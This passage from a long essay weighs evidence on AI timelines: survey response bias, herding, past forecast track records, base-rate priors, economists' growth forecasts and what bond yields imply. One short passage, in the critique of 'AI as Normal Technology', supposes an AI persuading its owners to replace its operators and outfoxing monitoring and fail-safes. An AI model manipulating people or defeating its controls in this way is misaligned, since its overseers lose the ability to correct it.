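AI Impacts has tried harder than most to avoid this problem. Its invitations don't mention risk, it pays people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Grace adds in *FAQ* that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, so dedicated safety researchers cannot be the reason for the result.

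That doesn't rule out a milder bias from the roughly 90% who never replied in 2024. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as other researchers, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%, and the median would fall below 10%. There is no direct evidence of an effect that large. Bias could also make the forecast dates too late. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Grace found that researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond but expected human-level AI sooner.

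Company staff have the best view of unreleased models, but their money and careers depend on AI succeeding. Safety researchers often chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious and perhaps close. Academics have less to gain from predicting that transformative AI is near, but most of them see new models only after release, and knowing the flaws in today's methods can easily lead them to underrate the next ones. An incentive to exaggerate does not prove that a forecast is wrong. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

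Herding is a bigger problem for the November forecasts than for the surveys. Christiano and Patel discussed their views with each other, and many forecasters revised their dates in response to the same METR report. Their agreement is worth less than it would be if they had reached it separately. A standard formula shows how much less. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, together they are worth as much as this number of independent forecasters:

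n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Large surveys have the same problem, because researchers read the same papers and use the same models. At a correlation of 0.2, AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents would provide about as much information as five independent forecasters, and surveying thousands more would add almost nothing.

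## How past AI forecasts have turned out

Some early AI researchers expected progress much sooner than it came. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965, he expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Two years later, Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

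Other computer scientists may have been more cautious than those who made the well-known public predictions. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. People tend to repeat bold predictions and forget cautious ones, so a list of famous predictions makes the field look more foolish than it was.

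### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 95 AI predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

If people give the same forecast of "about twenty years" in 1965, 1985 and 2005, we learn very little about AI from it. Twenty years is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will check the forecast soon.

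AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the finding about experts to a spreadsheet error. The database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts' predictions. An AI professor who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition could therefore count as a non-expert. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by type of person.

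| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but the groups look different. The recount removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more.

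It is also too early to score most of these predictions. AI Impacts later cut the database to 65 entries, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median predicted date of 2030 both before and after the changes.

The newer surveys fit the twenty-year pattern less neatly. Portfolio points out that researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. If they had been forecasting out of habit alone, the gap would have stayed constant, so they were probably responding to what AI could do. However, their latest answer falls in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular, which slightly weakens this inference.

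### Underestimates since 2022

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

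| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated language models would probably get all four of these results wrong, so they are not independent failures. Across all the questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and the experts expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

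In October 2026, Todd compared more recent forecasts with events, including forecasts Todd had made on the institute's expert panel.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
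| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast of the time horizon was better than most. He predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, which still looked on track in October.

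Todd blames two mistakes for the low benchmark forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd wrongly assumed it would slow about halfway back to its old pace. Todd also assumed that scores would rise in a straight line. When scores double every year, a score of 2% rises to 4% and a score of 10% rises to 20%. A forecaster who expects every rise to be two points, like the first, will predict 12% instead of 20%.

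### Mathematics arrives 28 years early

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

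A computer-checked proof of another followed in November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics that Alpöge had not fully mastered. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. Experts in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it within a day. AI Impacts' respondents had expected a result like this to take about thirty years, but it took less than two.

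Even with a median of 2054, each researcher could have given 2026 a small chance. Todd gave a 7% chance to a solution by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, which is close to the worst possible. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast did better, though help from AI is an easier test to meet. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted progress like this, and Gary Marcus dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

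Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. It could still be wide in fields where computers can't check answers.

### Forecasts that did better

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace just right.

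Another survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
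| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents were close on most of the benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of that error came from the survey, which used an OpenAI figure that was already months old. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold.

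These results also make it risky to move every forecast earlier just because past ones were too late. This group had already learned to expect fast progress, and it overestimated progress on software repairs. If forecasters have already corrected for their past bias, moving their forecasts earlier would make them too early.

### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Four years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a similar year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". It came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

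*AI 2027* owes some of its authority to how well an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted events. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's claims, including vague ones such as "the hype is building".

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

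One person graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The share judged fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last.

Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the technology. He expected companies to get better answers by letting models run for longer and by having several check each other's work, which is roughly how reasoning models and agents developed. He also expected AI revenue to cover training costs by 2023 and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He predicted American limits on chip sales to China, but expected them in 2024, two years after they actually began.

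Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda, chip supply and agent training were less accurate. His story describes a flood of AI propaganda, with Americans of different politics ending up on separate versions of the internet. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he accepts that he was basically wrong about propaganda, though he isn't sure how large its effect has been. He also thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

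This is an impressive record for 2021, but it was singled out in hindsight, because it was accurate, from the many predictions people made about AI that year. Kokotajlo thinks readers of *AI 2027* should give his earlier success some weight, but not treat it as decisive. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period, which makes it easier to get right, but it has to predict more technological changes correctly, including an intelligence explosion.

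Another well-known forecast has held up less clearly so far. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay "Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away.

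### Company leaders' dates

Leaders of AI companies have made some dated predictions that plainly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

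By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the four that failed was the scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

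Todd, who asks how late the predictions were, judges them much more favorably. Someone who heard a leader promise something in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18 months, would have done pretty well. Altman's prediction about agents fits this rule, since Kokotajlo calls 2026 the year of the AI assistant. Both methods are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. A year's delay matters more to a company deciding whether to hire this year than to a government planning for the next decade.

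The rule is much less reliable for bigger claims. A product that is six months late is probably nearly finished, but nobody knows how much work remains before AGI. Kokotajlo says that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. It is too early to say whether they will be one year late or twenty.

### What a good record can support

A forecaster who correctly predicted last year's benchmark results has shown some understanding of how fast models improve at tests, but this is weak evidence that they can predict takeoff, which nobody has observed. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

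People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about what high scores mean for real work, so a high score on FrontierMath does little to settle their disagreement.

A year of benchmark results may change the probability of a fast takeoff only slightly. Suppose a reader puts that probability at 30%, and last year's results were 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 0.43 (30 divided by 70) to 0.51, which raises the probability to only 34%.

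The 2022 tournament gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with how much long-term danger they expected, and the correlations were all close to zero. More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

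Forecasts of broad economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of benchmarks, with the major exception of AI companies' revenue. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 questions from a contest that began in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but the error was small enough that it could be chance. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story correctly showed none in 2026.

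A forecast that little will change is easy to get right, at least for a while. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The same formula would have done very well on GDP every year so far, but it would completely miss a takeoff, so its good record is no reason to trust it on whether one will happen.

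### Combining forecasts that disagree

A reader who can't tell which forecaster to believe can combine the forecasts. If three forecasters put the chance of some milestone by 2030 at 5%, 25% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 25%.

A third method averages the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.333 and 1.5.
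2. Multiply the odds together, which gives 0.026.
3. Take the cube root, because there are three forecasters. This is the geometric mean of the odds, 0.297.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.297 / 1.297 = 23%.

The three answers are fairly close here, but they come apart when one forecaster is nearly certain.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 60% | 30% | 25% | 23% |
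| 0.1%, 25%, 60% | 28% | 25% | 7% |
| 5%, 25%, 99% | 43% | 25% | 55% |

The mean makes sense if one of the three forecasters has the right view of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean of odds treats near-certainty as a sign of strong evidence, which is sensible if the forecaster at 0.1% knows something but disastrous if that forecaster is just overconfident. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that such overconfidence is common among experts. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are, and there is some evidence for using it. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, though no more accurate than extending the current trend.

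Readers can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. Counting the forecaster who gave 60% twice raises the mean from 30% to 37.5%, while counting the one who gave 5% twice instead lowers it to about 24%.

Choosing which forecasters' record to use is difficult. Superforecasters have the best-documented one, but it covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A forecast for 2040 looks about 5,000 days ahead. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on AI questions would favour the experts, but mostly because of a handful of related surprises. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, in September 2026, but its record also comes from questions that settle quickly.

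### Bets on catastrophe

Forecasters who bet on their predictions can lose money by being overconfident. Bets on benchmark scores are simple to settle, but bets on human extinction are not, because nobody who correctly predicted it would be alive to collect.

One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If we ignore interest, the bet is fair for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. But $100 invested for 13 years at 5% above inflation grows to about $189, which makes the bet fair at a probability of only 6%. The terms therefore reflect what each side could earn elsewhere as much as their beliefs.

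The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay more than a decade later, and someone who really expects the world to end has little reason to save. A bet on loss of control is even harder to settle, because people might survive it but disagree about whether it had happened, and there might be no working court or bank to make the loser pay.

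## What history and the economy suggest

Nobody has a scored record of forecasting AGI, but forecasters still need a starting probability. They can estimate one from how often similar efforts, known as a reference class, have succeeded. The most obvious reference class for AGI is past attempts to build it, all of which have failed so far.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds two imaginary observations to the real ones, one success and one failure. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (N + 1) / (N + 2).

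AI research began around 1956, with a workshop at Dartmouth College. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt, the chance that the next four fail too is:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 = 71/75, or about 95%

That leaves about a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. But a forecaster could count research effort instead of years. The table uses the illustrative assumptions that the next four years will contain as much effort as the previous 70 combined, and that total effort has doubled 20 times so far.

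| What counts as one attempt | Failures so far | Attempts in the next four years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 4 | 5% |
| A month | 840 | 48 | 5% |
| A fixed amount of effort | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A doubling of total effort | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Switching from years to months makes almost no difference, but switching from time to effort multiplies the answer by ten. The last two rows describe the same research. Counting fixed amounts assumes that each new unit of work is about as likely to succeed as the last, while counting doublings allows for AGI needing thousands of times more work than people have done so far. The rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

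It also has a more basic flaw. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon's failed predictions. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The paper bases this range on other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and on technologies that transformed work and society.

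Davidson's central initial guess is a 1 in 300 chance of AGI per year, and 70 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. That gives about a 1% chance of AGI in the next four years, a figure that depends almost entirely on the initial guess. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon.

His published estimates, from 2021, are for AGI arriving by 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

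| What counts as an attempt | Low first-attempt chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A percentage increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A percentage increase in computing power for the largest systems | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The estimates in the lower rows are higher because he expected the number of researchers and the supply of chips to grow quickly, which would allow more attempts in the same 15 years.

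A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson replies that the method doesn't require belief in literal trials, since the same mathematics describes a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. This answers the objection to the method, but the 1 in 300 figure is still largely a matter of judgment.

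By design, none of these estimates uses evidence about what AI can do, so they are only a starting point. To raise the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 5% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 18 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. A forecaster who starts from 1% needs evidence about 92 times as likely.

### Whether the forecasts are too wild to consider

The claim that AI will remake the world within decades sounds so absurd to some people that they see no need to weigh the evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky calls this a reasonable first reaction and tries to turn it into arguments that people can check. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report.

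Karnofsky thinks that when a claim seems too wild, a simple comparison usually makes it look very unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, we can compare it with the huge number of startups that weren't. For AI, people might compare this century with all the others. If humanity's past and future add up to at least 1,000 centuries, the chance that any given one is the most important is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky puts the chance that it is this century at 15–30%.

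Karnofsky replies that this is not a randomly chosen century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a hundred years. Davidson's method, which allows for how new the field is, gives 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own forecasts for transformative AI by those years are about 50% and two-thirds. Evidence seven or eight times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong would close either gap, a fairly modest burden of proof.

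Economic growth is a harder comparison for Karnofsky, because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and transformative AI might mean 100% a year. He points out that growth mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one projection of this trend reaches explosive growth (more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. The person who made the projection warned against reading it as more than a hint.

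Karnofsky also objects to dismissing claims just because they sound wild, since anyone who did live in the most important century would then wrongly conclude that they didn't. This is a good reason to examine the forecasts, but it doesn't make 2027 any more likely. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the growth record made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036, though he had not seen the recent evidence from inside AI companies.

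### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to both the hopeful and the frightening forecasts. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean they think it will be unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, and expect people to absorb it as they absorbed earlier inventions.

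In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a capability, such as a large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people then adopt the product early, perhaps to make simple apps, and much later everyone else adapts to it. Benchmarks measure the first stage and are a poor guide to whether a product is useful.

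The later stages are slower because they depend on institutions and physical work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better model doesn't speed up these steps much.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power. It argues that people became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent because it blurs this distinction. They would limit AI's power with methods engineers already use, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

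Critics can reply that capability is one way to get power, as in I. J. Good's story of a machine that persuades its owners to replace its operators. The engineering methods would help against a system that makes mistakes, but they are less reassuring against one that finds their weaknesses better than their designers can.

AI research can speed up without wide adoption, though, and for early dates this is the more important reply. An AI company invents the tool, turns it into a product and adopts it itself, without involving a hospital or regulator. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic happened this way. A shortage of computing power may still hold such a company back, and slow adoption elsewhere could reduce the revenue that pays for chips. But a superhuman AI researcher could exist before most offices had adopted AI.

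Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden economic transformation than against a sudden advance in AI research. It applies to loss of control only if AI systems need wide adoption to become dangerous.

The thesis that AI is a normal technology is also hard to test quickly. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gently criticised readers who had come around to the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, the impressive models of 2026 don't refute it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the thesis false.

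### Growth, jobs and AI use

The US economy grew at a revised annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and building data centres adds to GDP whether or not they prove useful.

Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of the period after ChatGPT appeared. In one, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

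AI use is growing, but it covered less than 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, which would be only about 0.3% of the US economy even if it all came from American customers.

These numbers are part of the reason the first year of a takeoff might hardly show up in GDP. Suppose AI's output starts at 0.3% of the economy and triples every year, which is slower than the two companies' revenue has been growing.

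| Year | AI's share of the economy at the end | Percentage points added to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8.1% | 5.4 |

The calculation is rough, because revenue leaves out some of the value users get and includes money spent abroad on chips. But the details don't change the overall pattern, in which growth would be typical of a good year in the first year and unprecedented in modern American history by the third.

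Steady GDP growth is good evidence that AI hasn't transformed the economy yet, but weak evidence that a takeoff won't begin next year. Earlier signs would appear first in research inside the AI companies, then in their revenue and orders for chips and power. After that, output might rise while employment falls in work that people can do remotely. This combination would be more informative than fast growth alone, because an ordinary boom usually brings more hiring.

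### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. They asked how the economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios were much like those the LEAP expert panel considered in 2025. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

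On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030 | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
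| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An extra percentage point of growth is a big change if it lasts. In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy is 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. They also expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%. AI would cause about half of that decline, or ten million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

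Still, 3.5% is strikingly low for an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. In a companion post with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the economists' reasons. Some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, the time it takes to build power stations, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy.

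The lack of a precedent is the weakest of these reasons, because machines that can do most work would be unprecedented too. Some economists' models do give far higher numbers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

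The economists are also less certain than their median forecasts suggest. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for growth runs from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over long-run outcomes was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Better benchmark results would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

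About 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the survey's group of especially well-known economists. Reweighting the answers to match the people invited made little difference. A bigger limitation is that the rapid scenario stops well short of superintelligence, so the study didn't measure what economists would expect after an intelligence explosion.

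### The argument from interest rates

Bond investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or if they expect to be dead, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

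The simplest version is a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how strongly people prefer to consume now, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 2% chance of extinction each year raises ρ, and therefore r, by about two percentage points.

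Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Later that year, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited low rates as evidence for the claim in its title. Long-term real rates have since risen a great deal.

| Date | Real yield on 30-year US government bonds |
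|---|---|
| End of 2021 | −0.6% |
| May 2023 | 1.6% |
| March 2026 | 2.75% |
| July 2026 | 2.87% |
| November 23, 2026 | 3.19% |

The July yield on 30-year TIPS was already the highest since the US reintroduced these bonds in 2010, as Richter (2026) reports in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. The latest figure comes from *US-Anleihen* (2026).

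In March, Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the argument, still considered the rate within historical norms. He said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that investors didn't seem strongly confident that 30% growth was coming soon, though rates were compatible with something like the late-1990s boom.

The words "strong confidence" matter because a moderate chance of transformative AI would raise a 30-year interest rate only slightly. If a bond makes a single payment after 30 years, and there is a 20% chance that the payment will be worthless because everyone is dead or too rich to need it, the bond loses 20% of its value. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points, and a 90% chance by 7.7.

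By this arithmetic, the rise since May 2023 would be consistent with investors raising their probability of such an outcome from zero to nearly 40%. But the same calculation starting from the end of 2021 gives 68%, and Richter attributes much of the early rise to the Federal Reserve ending its bond purchases. The method can't separate beliefs about AI from everything else that affects bonds.

Interest rates could have risen for many other reasons. Richter blames fears of inflation and new government debt. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes the rise since February mostly to government debt and to heavy borrowing by large companies, partly to pay for AI. That borrowing would raise rates even if AI turned out to be no more important than the internet.

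Economists disagree about whether interest rates should rise. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that they might not if AI makes future incomes much more uncertain, because people may save more as a precaution. The same is true if AI creates goods that people badly want, because extra money would then lose less of its value to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), by contrast, rates rise well before any breakthrough.

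*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how bond yields responded to 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields *fell* around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which online forecasters expected AGI sooner.

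On the simplest reading, these releases made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi list other possibilities. AI might enrich shareholders while buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer, or faster growth might make government debt safer. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Investors seem to take AI news seriously, but a forecaster can't tell from a change in yields whether they have become more hopeful or more afraid.
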